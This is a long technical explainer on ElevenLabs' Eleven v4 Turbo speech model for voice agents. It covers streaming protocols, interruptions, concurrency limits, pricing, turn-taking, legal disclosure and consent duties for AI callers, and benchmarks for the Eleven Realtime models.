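The application connects to `/v1/text-to-dialogue/stream-input`, sets the model ID to `eleven_v4_turbo`, and chooses an audio format. If it leaves out the model ID, it will run on the older v3 Conversational model, which is the default according to ElevenLabs' *WebSocket*.

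The application's first message registers the voice. It also includes the API key, unless the connection request already did. An app that runs in the caller's browser should send a single-use token instead, because anyone could read the key there. Voice settings and pronunciation dictionaries also go in the first message. The server does not accept them later, so changing them during a call requires a new connection.

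After that, the application forwards text as the language model generates it. Suppose a caller asks the dental practice whether her appointment was booked, and the model generates the reply, "Yes, it is booked."

| Sender | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Application | `{"voices": ["VOICE_ID"]}` | The server registers the voice. |
| Application | `{"inputs": [{"text": "Yes, it ", "voice_id": "VOICE_ID"}]}` | The server stores the text. |
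| Application | `{"inputs": [{"text": "is booked.", "voice_id": "VOICE_ID"}]}` | The server now holds 18 characters and four words. |
| Application | `{"flush": true}` | The server starts generating speech. |
| Server | `{"audio": "..."}`, usually several times | The application decodes and plays each piece. |
| Application | `{"keep_alive": true}` | The 20-second timer restarts. |
| Application | `{"close_socket": true}` | The server generates any text it still holds. |
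| Server | `{"is_final": true}` | The connection closes. |

This reply is shorter than the server's text threshold, so without the flush the server would keep waiting. If the application then sent nothing for 20 seconds, the connection would close, perhaps before the caller heard her answer.

The audio arrives in base64, which encodes binary data as text and makes it a third larger. The server sends a message after the last piece of audio to mark the end of each turn. With compressed formats such as MP3, a few bytes of the old turn can still arrive with the next one, because the encoder holds back a little audio. ElevenLabs recommends PCM, which is uncompressed, for applications that need an exact boundary between turns.

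The next reply should start with `"new_turn": true` so that its intonation starts fresh. Between replies, the application needs to send a keep-alive message about every ten seconds, because a slow tool call or a caller looking for her insurance card can easily leave a gap of more than 20 seconds.

### Moving from Flash

Switching a Flash application to Eleven v4 Turbo takes more than changing the model name, because Flash uses the older Text to Speech WebSocket, which doesn't accept v3 or v4 models.

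ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech vs Text to Dialogue WebSockets* says that the two protocols serve different purposes, but gives no technical reason for the restriction. The older protocol fixes one voice in the connection's address and takes plain text, so an application cannot mark a new speaker or a new turn. The larger v4 model needs both markers for dialogue. Turbo could probably work without them, since it has only one voice per connection and ElevenLabs accepts it in ordinary text-to-speech requests. The restriction therefore seems to be a choice about the interface rather than a limit of the model.

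| | Flash | Eleven v4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Path | `/v1/text-to-speech/{voice_id}/stream-input` | `/v1/text-to-dialogue/stream-input` |
| Voice | in the path | in the first message and with every piece of text |
| Text | a plain string | a list of `inputs` |
| Text buffer | adjustable | about 40 characters and eight words, unless the application flushes |
| Inactivity limit | adjustable | 20 seconds |
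| End marker | `isFinal` | `is_final` |
| Counts towards the concurrency limit | only while generating audio | as long as the connection is open |

Code that still checks for `isFinal` as the end marker will never detect the end of the audio. ElevenLabs also lists SSML, a markup language for pauses and pronunciation, only for the older protocol, so developers should check any SSML in existing prompts and templates.

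Applications moving from Flash v2.5 should have no trouble with languages, since ElevenLabs' list for the v4 family includes all 32 that Flash v2.5 supports. Moving from v3 Conversational needs more care, because Irish, Yoruba and Chichewa are on the v3 list but not the v4 list. The v4 list may be incomplete, though, since ElevenLabs introduces it with "including". An application can set a language code to enforce a language, but the server ignores codes that the model does not support, so a wrong code may go unnoticed until someone listens to the audio.

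### Ordinary HTTP requests

Turbo works with ordinary HTTP requests as well as the WebSocket, which is the method given in ElevenLabs' model list. According to ElevenLabs' release notes, *Swift SDK v4*, text-to-speech requests to Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo now accept up to 100,000 characters (about 100 minutes of audio), up from 10,000. TanStack's *ElevenLabs*, a guide to a JavaScript toolkit, also lists Turbo for a function that turns one text into one audio clip.

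Turbo can very probably stream its audio over HTTP, because ElevenLabs applies the new limit to every text-to-speech endpoint that accepts the model, and one of its endpoints is for streaming. Neither source confirms this, but a single test request would show whether it works.

With HTTP streaming, the server can send audio in pieces, but the application has to supply the whole text at the start. This is fine for a fixed greeting or the practice's opening hours. If the language model is still writing the reply, the application would have to send the text in separate requests, waiting for at least a full sentence before each one.

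Separate requests can also make the tone jump between sentences. ElevenLabs' *Stream dialogue* describes fields meant to reduce this, which hold up to 100 characters of the text before and after the current request, though not every model supports them. The dialogue endpoint has a much lower practical limit on request length than the text-to-speech endpoints. ElevenLabs recommends at most 2,000 characters per request, because audio from longer ones can stop early.

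### When the caller interrupts

If a caller talks over the agent, the application has to silence the old reply and start a new one. The multi-context WebSocket is designed for this and divides a connection into contexts, each with its own label, text buffer and voice. One connection can hold five contexts at once, according to ElevenLabs' *Multi-Context WebSocket*.

Suppose the agent is listing Thursday's free times in a context called `reply-1` when the caller says, "Actually, Friday would be better." The application should then:

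1. stop playback and delete any audio still waiting to play, including audio in the phone platform's buffer
2. stop forwarding the language model's text to `reply-1`
3. send `{"context_id": "reply-1", "close_context": true}`
4. register the voice in a new context, `reply-2`, and send the new answer there

Turbo's server may have generated several seconds of speech ahead of playback, so the agent would keep talking if the application skipped the first step. When the application closes the context, the server first turns any text left in the buffer into speech and sends it, so the application has to discard everything labelled `reply-1`.

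The order of the second and third steps also matters, because sending text to a context that is closing is a protocol error that makes the server close the whole connection. One late word from the language model could therefore cut off the new reply as well as the old one.

The conversation history should also include only the part of the answer that the caller heard. If the application turns on `sync_alignment`, the server can attach the timing of each character to the audio. When playback stops after 1.2 seconds, the application can delete from the history every character that starts after that point. Otherwise the language model may respond as if the caller had heard all of Thursday's times.

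ElevenLabs' documentation is inconsistent about whether Turbo works with the multi-context WebSocket. The technical reference lists v3 and v4 models as accepted, but the guide that compares the protocols excludes v4. The reference is more likely to be current, since much of the guide still describes the dialogue connection as a v3 feature. Developers should test the combination before designing an agent around it.

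The single-stream connection has no command for cancelling a reply. An application can discard the old audio until the end-of-turn message arrives, but the new reply may have to wait behind the old one. It can instead open a second connection for the new reply, but both connections count toward the customer's limit until the first one closes.

### How many calls can run at once

ElevenLabs counts Turbo's open connections against a separate limit that depends on the customer's plan. For Flash, it counts only the requests that are generating audio at that moment. Speech takes much less time to generate than to play, so a low Flash limit can support many calls at once. ElevenLabs estimates that a limit of five supports about 100 conversations in which the agent and the caller talk about equally.

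| Plan | Open Turbo connections | Flash requests at once | Calls those Flash requests could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 14 | 4 | about 80 |
| Creator | 35 | 10 | about 200 |
| Pro | 70 | 20 | about 400 |
| Scale or Business | 105 | 30 | about 600 |

ElevenLabs says it set the Turbo limits to account for the different way of counting. But it estimates that a customer who keeps one connection open per call can handle less than a fifth as many calls with Turbo as with Flash. This could be the biggest drawback of moving to Turbo for a busy call centre without the higher limits of an enterprise contract.

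Flash requests over the limit go into a queue, which typically adds only about 50 ms. The server rejects Turbo connections over the limit with the error `too_many_concurrent_requests`, so the 106th simultaneous caller on the Scale plan would hear nothing. Flash has its own limit, so it would be a sensible fallback for that call.

Developers can fit more calls within the Turbo limit by closing each connection while the caller is speaking, but they then have to reconnect before each reply. If Turbo supports multi-context connections, they might also run two calls over one connection. Each call would still have a spare context for interruptions, but a protocol error in one would disconnect both.

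### Phone formats and server regions

A phone agent should request audio in the format the line already uses, which is usually μ-law for Twilio, according to ElevenLabs. European phone systems often use the similar A-law format, which ElevenLabs added at a sample rate of 8 kHz, according to its release notes, *Speech to text*. Both formats store one byte per sample, so a second of speech at 8 kHz takes 8,000 bytes, or about 10,700 after base64 encoding. If the application requested MP3, it would have to decode the audio and re-encode it before the caller could hear it.

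Phone formats also don't support some of the audio effects that ElevenLabs offers for HTTP requests. Reverb and panning produce stereo sound, and the server rejects requests that combine them with μ-law or A-law.

The distance to the server can add more delay than a faster model saves. In August 2025, ElevenLabs announced servers outside the US to reduce delay for customers elsewhere (*Changelog*, 2025). It also runs separate environments in the EU, India and Singapore for customers who must keep their data there. ElevenLabs has not published a list of the regions that host Turbo, so a developer should measure the delay from the server that will run the agent. Enterprise customers can turn off logging, which may matter to a dental practice whose agent reads out patients' details.

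### Voice settings

Outside companies and ElevenLabs give conflicting accounts of which settings affect Turbo. Bolna, which runs a voice agent platform, warns its customers that `speed`, `style` and `similarity_boost` have no effect. It says that only stability does, and that its value is rounded to the nearest of 0, 0.5 or 1. Bolna gives the same rules for v3 Conversational.

ElevenLabs' release notes suggest that the v4 family has more controls than that. At the v4 launch, ElevenLabs added a similarity setting to its dialogue requests. Later notes mention a continuous stability range for Eleven v4 and a speed value in the saved settings of v4 audio. These notes do not show that the same settings work in Turbo, and Bolna may have copied its rules from v3. A developer who needs slower speech can generate one sentence at two speed settings and compare the lengths of the audio. If the lengths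 match, the developer can use an audio tag such as [slow] instead.

Turbo also has a `clone_strength` setting for professional voice clones that the customer has trained for v4. It runs from 0 to 1 and controls how closely the voice follows the speaker's recordings. ElevenLabs recommends 0 for most uses. A higher value might suit a company whose customers know the speaker well, but it could make the delivery less flexible.

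### Support in other tools

Many developers use Turbo through another company's platform, which may offer only part of what ElevenLabs does. Bolna lists 74 languages for Turbo, the same number as for v3 Conversational, so it has probably reused the v3 list. ElevenLabs advertises more than 90 languages for Turbo and names 91. A customer who needs one of the newer languages, such as Amharic, Lao or Zulu, should check whether Bolna offers it or connect to ElevenLabs directly.

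Almost all ElevenLabs voices on Bolna work with Turbo. A few do not work on v4, and Bolna hides them when a customer selects the model. A company that already uses one of those voices would have to choose another or stay on an older model.

Bolna also has a buffer setting, which defaults to 250. Values of 100 to 150 let the agent start sooner, but the speech may break up if ElevenLabs is slow to deliver the rest. Bolna advises customers with choppy audio to raise the setting to between 350 and 400, though this may lose part of Turbo's speed advantage.

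Bolna still recommends Turbo v2.5 for most agents and says it has lower latency than v4 Turbo, but publishes no measurements to support this. Vapi's median of 265 ms for Turbo v2.5 makes the claim doubtful. ElevenLabs has also deprecated Turbo v2.5. Because the names are similar, a customer who asks for "ElevenLabs Turbo" could get either model.

### What the speech costs

ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, announced a two-week launch price of $11 per million characters for Eleven v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* now lists it at $0.04 per 1,000 characters, or $40 per million. This is half the price of Eleven v4 and the same as Flash and v3 Conversational.

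Take a five-minute call in which the agent talks half the time, at 825 characters a minute, or roughly 150 words. The agent speaks for 2.5 minutes, so the call uses

2.5 × 825 = 2,062.5 characters

At the list price, the speech costs 2.0625 × $0.04 = $0.0825, or about 8 cents. Speech for the same call would have cost about 2 cents during the launch offer and would cost 16.5 cents with Eleven v4. A company that handles 100,000 such calls a month would pay $8,250 for Turbo's speech.

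ElevenLabs assumes about 1,000 characters a minute in its own estimates, which would raise the cost of the call to 10 cents. If ElevenLabs bills audio tags like other text, a [cheerfully] in each of 20 replies would add 240 characters, or about one cent. Interruptions probably cost money too, because the server may already have generated words that the caller never hears.

A cascade has other costs besides speech generation. Transcribing all five minutes with Scribe v3 Live, ElevenLabs' speech recognition model for live audio, costs another 1.8 cents, and the language model and phone line cost extra.

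Larger subscriptions do not make Turbo cheaper per character. The $99 Pro plan includes 2,475,000 characters, enough for 1,200 of these calls at the same 8.25 cents each. For Turbo, the larger plans mainly add simultaneous connections, up to a limit of 105 on the Scale plan, which costs $299 a month. The Business plan costs $990 a month and has the same limit.

Artificial Analysis places Turbo among the best combinations of quality and price, but the list price also makes Turbo's sound quality harder to infer from that placement. Turbo costs less than the $49 per million characters that Cartesia charged for Sonic 3.5, so it could be in that group with a lower rating than Sonic 3.6.

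Turbo, Flash and v3 Conversational all cost the same per character. ElevenLabs' *How to choose the right model* recommends Turbo for agents that need the most expressive delivery and describes Flash as another low-latency option. Flash still makes sense for a company that needs hundreds of simultaneous calls on a standard plan, or that already has a working Flash agent and little use for audio tags. For a new agent with fewer simultaneous calls, Turbo offers more control over the voice.

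## Eleven v4 Turbo in ElevenAgents: phone lines, support and sales calls

ElevenAgents supplies the rest of the cascade around Eleven v4 Turbo, so a company does not have to connect the stages itself. According to ElevenLabs, each agent combines speech recognition, a language model that the customer chooses, text-to-speech and turn detection. A company can add tools, such as its booking calendar, and a knowledge base of documents that the agent searches for answers. For phone calls, it can connect a Twilio number or its existing phone system. The platform keeps transcripts, reports the delay of individual turns, and sends an alert when failures exceed a threshold or rise sharply.

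ElevenLabs charges $0.08 for each additional call minute, whichever speech model the agent uses, and bills the language model separately. A five-minute call therefore costs 40 cents plus the language model. Turbo's speech and live transcription for the same call cost about 10 cents through the API, so the customer pays roughly 30 cents for turn detection, hosting and tools.

### Turbo is the default for new agents

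Shortly after the launch, ElevenLabs changed the default speech model for agents from the English-only Flash v2 to Eleven v4 Turbo. Agents created through the API without a specified speech model now use Turbo. Older agents presumably keep the model saved in their settings. To switch one in the dashboard, the developer opens the agent's voice panel, selects V4 Turbo under "TTS model family" and publishes the change. Expressive Mode then turns on automatically, but the developer can turn it off.

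Turbo is also a backup. If v3 Conversational fails during a call, the platform tries Turbo first, then Eleven v4, then Flash. It no longer falls back to Eleven v3, which used to make the voice change mid-call.

### Starting a reply before the caller has certainly finished

When a caller pauses, the agent can wait until it is nearly certain she has finished, or start writing a reply while still unsure. ElevenLabs calls the second approach speculative turn-taking. Its *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* lists this as a feature of v3 Conversational, but its JavaScript SDK includes it among the general turn settings, so it should work with Turbo too.

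Deepgram, which sells speech recognition for voice agents, has published the logic of its own version, and ElevenLabs' is probably similar. In Deepgram's version:

1. The recognizer becomes moderately confident that the caller has finished, and the application sends the transcript to the language model.
2. The language model starts writing a reply, which the caller does not hear yet.
3. If she starts talking again, the application cancels the reply and waits for the next pause.
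4. If the recognizer becomes highly confident that she has finished, the agent delivers the reply it has already started.

The possible saving is easy to work out. Let *g* be the time from the caller's last word to the early guess, *c* the time to the confirmation, and *m* the time the language model needs to write enough text for the speech model to start. Without the early guess, the text is ready at *c* + *m*. With it, the text is ready at *g* + *m*, but the agent cannot use it before *c*. The saving is therefore

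min(*m*, *c* − *g*)

Suppose the guess comes 200 ms after the caller's last word and the confirmation after 500 ms. With Twilio's 375 ms to the first token and another 130 ms for Turbo's eight words, *m* is 505 ms. Starting at the guess makes the text ready after 705 ms, compared with 1,005 ms when waiting for the confirmation. The 300 ms saved is more than four times the published latency difference between Turbo and v3 Conversational.

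Savings in practice seem to be somewhat smaller. Telnyx, a phone company that also hosts voice agents, turned on early replies by default for agents that use Deepgram's Flux recognizer. Telnyx's *Eager end-of-turn enabled by default for Deepgram Flux STT* (2026) reports that early replies, when triggered, cut the median delay by about 150 ms and saved about 350 ms in the slowest 5% of cases. ElevenLabs gives no comparable figures for its own platform.

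### What a wrong guess costs

If the caller was only pausing, the language model has processed the prompt and generated part of a reply that won't be used. Telnyx estimates that saving 150 to 250 ms takes 50% to 70% more language model calls, so a conversation with 20 replies would need 30 to 34 calls. ElevenLabs also warns that speculative turns may raise language model costs, which its customers pay on top of the $0.08 a minute.

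A wrong guess can do more harm if the agent acts on it. Suppose a patient says, "Cancel my Thursday appointment," pauses, and adds, "if you have anything on Friday." The application can discard a reply nobody has heard, but it can't take back a cancellation the calendar has already processed. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* describes a setting that delays a chosen tool until it is certain that the caller has finished. The setting is off by default, so developers have to turn it on for each tool that needs it.

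On ElevenAgents, the tools for transferring a call and hanging up can wait for the agent to finish speaking, which should prevent a transfer or hang-up based on an early guess. Bookings and refunds may not have the same protection. The simplest precaution is for the agent to ask a question such as "Shall I cancel Thursday?" and call the tool only after the caller says yes.

The detector can also confirm the end of a turn before the caller has finished. The agent then talks over the caller, and discarding text can't hide the interruption. Builders mainly control this risk with the turn eagerness setting.

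### Settings for turn-taking and silence

ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* describes most of the controls, and the software kit adds the one for spelling.

| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Turn eagerness | how soon the agent treats a pause as the end of a turn | eager, normal or patient |
| Patience for spelling | extra waiting while the caller spells a name or number | automatic or off |
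| Soft timeout | when the agent says a filler such as "Let me think..." | off by default; 0.5 to 8 seconds |
| Take turn after silence | when the agent prompts a caller who has gone quiet | 1 to 30 seconds |
| Maximum duration | when the platform ends the conversation | 10 minutes by default; 1 minute to 2 hours |

A builder can change the eagerness during a call. Patient mode suits steps where the caller reads out something like an insurance number, and eager mode suits quick questions.

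ElevenLabs recommends a soft timeout of 3 seconds, after which the agent says a filler phrase. This is sensible, since participants in Maslych and colleagues' experiment found waits beyond 4 seconds the hardest to tolerate. The default filler, "Hhmmmm...yeah.", is a poor response to a question like "Have you lost my records?" because it can sound like a yes. Builders can write their own filler, or have a small language model choose one based on the last few messages.

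The platform also shortens the wait without guessing. It sends partial transcripts as soon as the recognizer produces them, which removes up to 100 ms. The agent starts speaking once it has enough words and a comma, instead of waiting for a full sentence.

New agents use Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as their language model unless the builder chooses another. Some models have a fast tier that costs more per token. Agents can call several tools at once. The prompt editor warns builders about details that change on every turn, such as the current time, because they prevent the language model's provider from reusing work it has already done on the prompt.

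### How the agent chooses its tone

The language model largely determines a reply's emotional tone before the reply reaches Turbo, through the wording and any audio tags. ElevenLabs lets builders suggest up to 20 tags for an agent, each with a note about when to use it. Turbo then bases its tone on the text, the tags and the conversation so far.

It is less clear how agents use the caller's voice. ElevenLabs says agents adapt to how users sound, but the use it describes in detail is turn-taking. The recognizer picks up emotional cues and speech patterns, which help the platform decide whether a "yeah" is a complete answer or the start of a longer one. The recognizer does label emotion, because ElevenLabs' release notes list a fix for labels such as "{neutral}" appearing in live transcripts.

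It is less clear whether those labels reach the language model or Turbo. If they reach neither, an instruction to comfort callers who sound upset can work only when the caller's words show distress. Inworld's TTS-2 avoids this problem by using the recording of the caller. ElevenAgents builders can test for the problem by saying the same sentence calmly and then tearfully, and comparing the replies.

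ElevenLabs warns that expressiveness varies between voices and languages, so a builder should repeat the test in each language the agent speaks.

### An inbound support call

Suppose a patient calls the dental practice. Twilio passes the call to ElevenAgents. If the agent is already at capacity, the platform puts her in a queue, which now holds up to 400 callers per agent, according to ElevenLabs.

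The agent greets her, and she explains that she is flying on Saturday. When she pauses, the language model starts a reply. It retrieves the practice's emergency policy from the knowledge base and calls the calendar tool. The agent says, "Let me look at tomorrow," which fills much of the wait while the tool runs.

The calendar returns a free slot at 8:30, and Turbo voices the offer in a reassuring tone. If the patient interrupts, the platform stops the audio and processes her speech. It waits longer while she spells her surname. The language model then books the appointment. When she asks whether her insurance will pay for a new crown, the agent transfers her to a receptionist.

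Other people talking near the caller can cause transcription errors and false interruptions. Enterprise customers can have the agent detect a second voice and ask the caller to move somewhere quieter. The agent asks at most once per conversation, and the caller cannot interrupt the request.

After the call, the platform can check whether the agent met the practice's goals, extract details such as the appointment time, and send them to the practice's software. By default, the platform ends conversations after ten minutes, so a support line with complicated cases needs a higher limit.

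### Were Turbo and ElevenAgents optimized as one system?

Staniszewski and Dabkowski argue that the joint optimization makes agents more expressive, reliable and responsive. By contrast, they say, users can't refine the output for their own needs when a company combines several vendors' products.

Some evidence suggests that ElevenLabs designed these components together. When it introduced v3 Conversational, ElevenLabs said it had developed the speech model and the new turn-taking system in parallel. The recognizer passes emotional cues to the turn detector, and choosing Turbo switches on Expressive Mode. A customer would otherwise have to build these connections.

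But the "one system" usually excludes the language model, which is often the slowest stage and which most customers get from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Improving Turbo and ElevenAgents can let the language model start sooner, but it can't make an outside model generate text faster.

The joint work also left integration bugs. After the launch, ElevenLabs fixed one that made agents with v4 voices say a filler right after the greeting or a tool call. It fixed another in which a reply containing only tags could leave a turn open until the call dropped. Such bugs are common in new software, but they weaken the argument that parts from a single vendor already fit together.

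The launch post gives no response delay for a complete agent, with or without the joint work. Before Turbo came out, ElevenLabs described ElevenAgents as "optimized for sub-100ms turnaround on internal benchmarks". That figure cannot cover the whole delay a caller hears, because the company's illustrative budget for a well-placed agent is 680 ms. Meyer and colleagues provide the best outside figure, a median of 2.18 seconds for ElevenLabs' system, but it does not isolate Turbo's contribution.

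A fair speed comparison between ElevenAgents and another framework would run Turbo in both, with the same language model, server region and turn detection settings. The experiments feature in ElevenAgents compares the response latency of two versions of an agent and gives a 95% interval for the difference. Customers can use it to compare Turbo with Flash on real calls, but not to compare ElevenAgents with a rival platform.

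### The case for combining several vendors

LiveKit's *Making voice agents sound human with expressive mode* describes a counterexample, a sample agent that uses Deepgram for speech recognition, Google's Gemma 4 31B as the language model and Fish Audio's S2.1 Pro for speech. The developer turns on expressive delivery with one setting. Expressive mode works with any language model, but only with speech models that support its markup.

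LiveKit also makes the opposite choice about when to start speaking, grouping sentences into larger chunks instead of starting at a comma. It found that this kept emotion and pitch steadier within a turn, and says the added delay is not meaningful, especially with a language model suited to voice. The delay depends heavily on how fast the model generates text. Thirty words are about 40 tokens, which take 500 ms to generate at 80 tokens per second but only 100 ms at 400 tokens per second.

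The strongest reason to combine vendors is probably being able to replace one of them. Four models led Artificial Analysis' preference leaderboard between August and late November. A LiveKit developer can switch to a better voice and keep the rest of the agent, whereas an ElevenAgents customer depends on ElevenLabs to catch up. A second speech vendor is also a backup if the first has an outage, while the backups for v3 Conversational in ElevenAgents are all ElevenLabs models.

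Still, an intermediary can be slow to adopt a new model. ElevenAgents customers could use Turbo from launch day, but Salesforce uses ElevenLabs voices in its own agent platform with a different default. *Configure Voice Models in Agent Script* lists v3 Conversational as the default for most languages, and customers using Salesforce's visual builder cannot choose another model.

A delay can also be harder to trace when several companies share the work. In September 2025, a Vapi customer posted a log under the title *Latency Issues w/ 11Labs (Urgent)*. One turn took 8.9 seconds, but ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 accounted for only 240 ms. The language model took 3.9 seconds to produce its first token. About another 3.9 seconds was unlabeled and may have been a second call to the language model. This is a single turn, but it shows why a builder should check how long each stage took before replacing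 the voice model.

### Results from customers

ElevenLabs (2026) reports that its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. It also reports an analysis of its customers in which voice agents resolved issues 31% faster than chat agents on average.

ElevenLabs published both figures two days after it released Turbo, so they almost entirely reflect older voices. The 31% figure compares voice agents with text chat, not with human staff. It may partly reflect the difference between speaking and typing, or people raising different problems by phone than by chat. The company names customers such as Stripe, Deutsche Telekom and the government of Greece, but gives no separate results for them.

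### A batch of outbound sales calls

For a sales campaign, the company uploads a spreadsheet of phone numbers. ElevenLabs' *Batch calling* explains that other columns can hold details about each person, such as a name, which the agent uses in the conversation. The company then picks an agent and starts the calls or schedules them for later.

Many calls will reach a machine. With Twilio's answering machine detection, the company can tell the platform to hang up on voicemail or a fax line. The company has to set a rule for each kind of answer that should end the call, because a rule for voicemail won't end calls answered by a fax machine.

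When a person answers, the call runs much like the support call, except that the agent speaks first and the person did not ask for the conversation. A slow reply may matter more here, because a person who hears silence after "Hello?" can hang up. The company can follow the batch as it runs, and ElevenLabs provides a report on each call. The results show whether each call reached a person, voicemail, a busy line or nobody.

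A thousand one-minute calls on ElevenAgents cost $80, plus charges for the language model and the phone line. Legal penalties for calling people without their consent can be far higher.

### Legal duties of AI callers

On 8 February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). The ruling confirmed that AI callers come under the existing rules for robocalls, which generally require the recipient's prior consent. For marketing calls, that consent must be in writing. The caller must also identify the business behind the call, and a marketing call must offer a way to opt out of future calls.

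People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, and courts can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly. A thousand sales calls without consent could cost at least $500,000. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. A company would be unwise to rely on that ruling, since a synthetic voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" quite well.

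ElevenLabs' *TCPA Compliance* notes that the TCPA generally does not cover calls customers make to a company, so compliance is much easier for the dental practice's support line than for a sales campaign. The guide also warns that many states have their own rules for telemarketing and AI voices, some of them stricter.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. On both inbound and outbound calls, the provider must disclose this clearly by the start of the first interaction. A company that builds an agent and runs it under its own name may count as the provider, even if ElevenLabs supplies the technology.

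Article 50 does not require disclosure when it is obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are talking to AI. Companies should not rely on this exception if their agent has a convincing voice, because the more natural it sounds, the less obvious it is that the caller is talking to AI. It is safest to disclose this in the greeting, for example, "Hello, this is the practice's AI assistant." ElevenLabs recommends disabling interruptions for messages that the caller must hear in full, such as legal notices.

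The article also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the audio in a form that software can detect. If an agent's voice imitates a real person and could pass as genuine, the company using the agent may have a separate duty to disclose that the voice is a deepfake.

### Consent for cloned voices

Eleven v4 needs only ten seconds of audio to clone a voice, according to Webrazzi. Many people's voicemail greetings are that long, so the need for a recording offers little protection against cloning.

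ElevenLabs requires customers to have the rights and consent for any voice they clone. It relies largely on the customer's word for an instant clone, which needs only a short sample. The check is stronger for a professional clone because the speaker has to verify the voice by reading a text aloud, and an old recording would not contain the right words.

ElevenLabs also compares samples for instant clones with a set of protected voices and can block a match. If the protected voice is in ElevenLabs' public library, the customer can add that version instead. The check helps actors and other well-known speakers whose voices are in the set, but it cannot recognize a private person whose voice has not been included.

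For the dental practice, the clearest arrangement is written permission from the employee whose voice it clones. The agreement should cover what happens to the clone if the employee leaves and what kinds of calls the agent will make, because an employee who agreed to a recorded greeting has not necessarily agreed to have their voice used for sales calls.

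## October and November 2026: ElevenLabs sells the whole voice agent as one model

A company that uses ElevenAgents normally chooses the language model, the voice and the turn-taking settings, then tests how they work together. Eleven Realtime, which ElevenLabs launched on 20 October 2026, comes with most of those choices already made. The developer names one model, sends it the caller's audio and receives speech. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) describes two versions. V1 Mini, the cheaper one, is for assistants, tutors and game characters, while V1 Max is for support calls and other work with several steps. Both support more than 90 languages and can use any of the about 17,000 voices in ElevenLabs' library.

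Builders can select a Realtime model inside ElevenAgents and keep the platform's phone lines, knowledge base and monitoring. Developers can also use the models through a separate Realtime API. Its format follows OpenAI's Realtime API, so an app written for OpenAI may need only a new address and model name. Apps that connect over WebRTC, a common protocol for live audio in browsers, have to switch to a WebSocket first.

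### A cascade under one name

"Speech to speech" usually describes fused models, but Eleven Realtime is a cascade of a speech recognizer, a turn detector, a language model and a text-to-speech model, which ElevenLabs tuned together. Kim says this openly, and justifies the label by arguing that customers send audio in, get audio out and use one model ID. The label is a fair description of the interface, but not of how the system works internally.

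ElevenLabs has not disclosed which text-to-speech model supplies Realtime's voice, but it is probably Eleven v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs refers readers to the v4 list for Realtime's supported languages, and Realtime agents have a clone strength slider, a setting for voice clones trained for the v4 models. The slower Eleven v4 is an unlikely choice for live calls, which leaves Turbo. ElevenLabs does name Turbo as the default voice of Realtime Translation, a separate product that translates speech while the person is still talking.

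### What a cascade offers, and what it loses

Kim's main argument for a cascade is that every step produces text. If a patient asks to move an appointment to Thursday and the agent books Tuesday, the transcript shows whether the recognizer misheard the day or the language model made the wrong decision. ElevenAgents can also use the text to check replies against a company's rules and to remove personal details. A builder could run a separate transcriber alongside a fused model, but its transcript might not match what the fused model responded to.

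A cascade also lets builders replace the language model. ElevenLabs' *cascaded vs fused models* argues that a fused network offers "little path forward" to a team that wants to switch to a stronger language model next month. ElevenLabs selects the language model in Eleven Realtime and does not name it. Customers who want to choose the model themselves have to use the configurable pipeline, which ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents* lists as the alternative to a Realtime model.

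A single interface does not require this restriction. Hugging Face's *hugging voice* describes an open-source cascade that also accepts connections written for OpenAI's API, but lets developers replace every stage. Hugging Face built the cascade after using OpenAI's service for a small robot, and says the cascade costs $0.25 an hour to serve. Inworld sells a similar cascade with replaceable parts.

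Supporters of fused models argue that separate stages add work and delay. *Building real-time voice assistants with Amazon Nova Sonic compared to cascading architectures*, an Amazon article republished by HKU SPACE, notes that each component of a cascade needs its own computing resources, monitoring and maintenance. This is a real burden for a company that runs its own cascade, but with Eleven Realtime, ElevenLabs does this work instead.

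Kim concedes that handoffs between stages used to add latency, but a fused model is not necessarily faster. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to produce audio at minimal reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Eleven Realtime v1 Max takes 0.57 seconds.

The loss of tone is harder to fix in a cascade. A fused model can respond to the sound of the caller's voice, which an ordinary transcript leaves out. Cascade builders can add emotion labels to the transcript or pass the recording to a later stage, as Inworld does with TTS-2. ElevenLabs has not said whether Eleven Realtime does either, and none of its published test results measures responses to a caller's tone.

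Meanwhile, OpenAI has moved some work out of its voice model. GPT-Live-1, released to developers on 10 September 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. It can also delegate deeper reasoning and actions to other models and tools, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* describes a customer-service test in which the voice model is instructed to pass task reasoning and tool calls to a backend model. The voice model still has direct access to the caller's tone, but part of the system now has a handoff much like a cascade's.

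### How Mini and Max performed

Artificial Analysis tested both Realtime models, and Kim published the results. The table sets them beside earlier results for OpenAI's and Google's models.

| Test | v1 Max | v1 Mini | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio, correct answers | 98.8% | 75.9% | GPT-Realtime-2: 96.6% |
| Average time to start speaking | 0.57 s | 0.62 s | GPT-Realtime-2: 1.12 to 2.33 s |
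| Full-Duplex-Bench | 94.1% | 95.8% | no comparable figure |
| Preference in live conversations | 998 | 988 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview: 1,046 |
| Tool tasks completed | 87.1% | 60.3% | GPT-Realtime-2.1 High: 91.5% |

Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* describes four groups of 250 questions, read by 23 synthetic voices. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, several people accuse or vouch for one another, and the model has to work out whether the last one is telling the truth. Other questions involve counting objects, following directions and judging whether an argument is valid.

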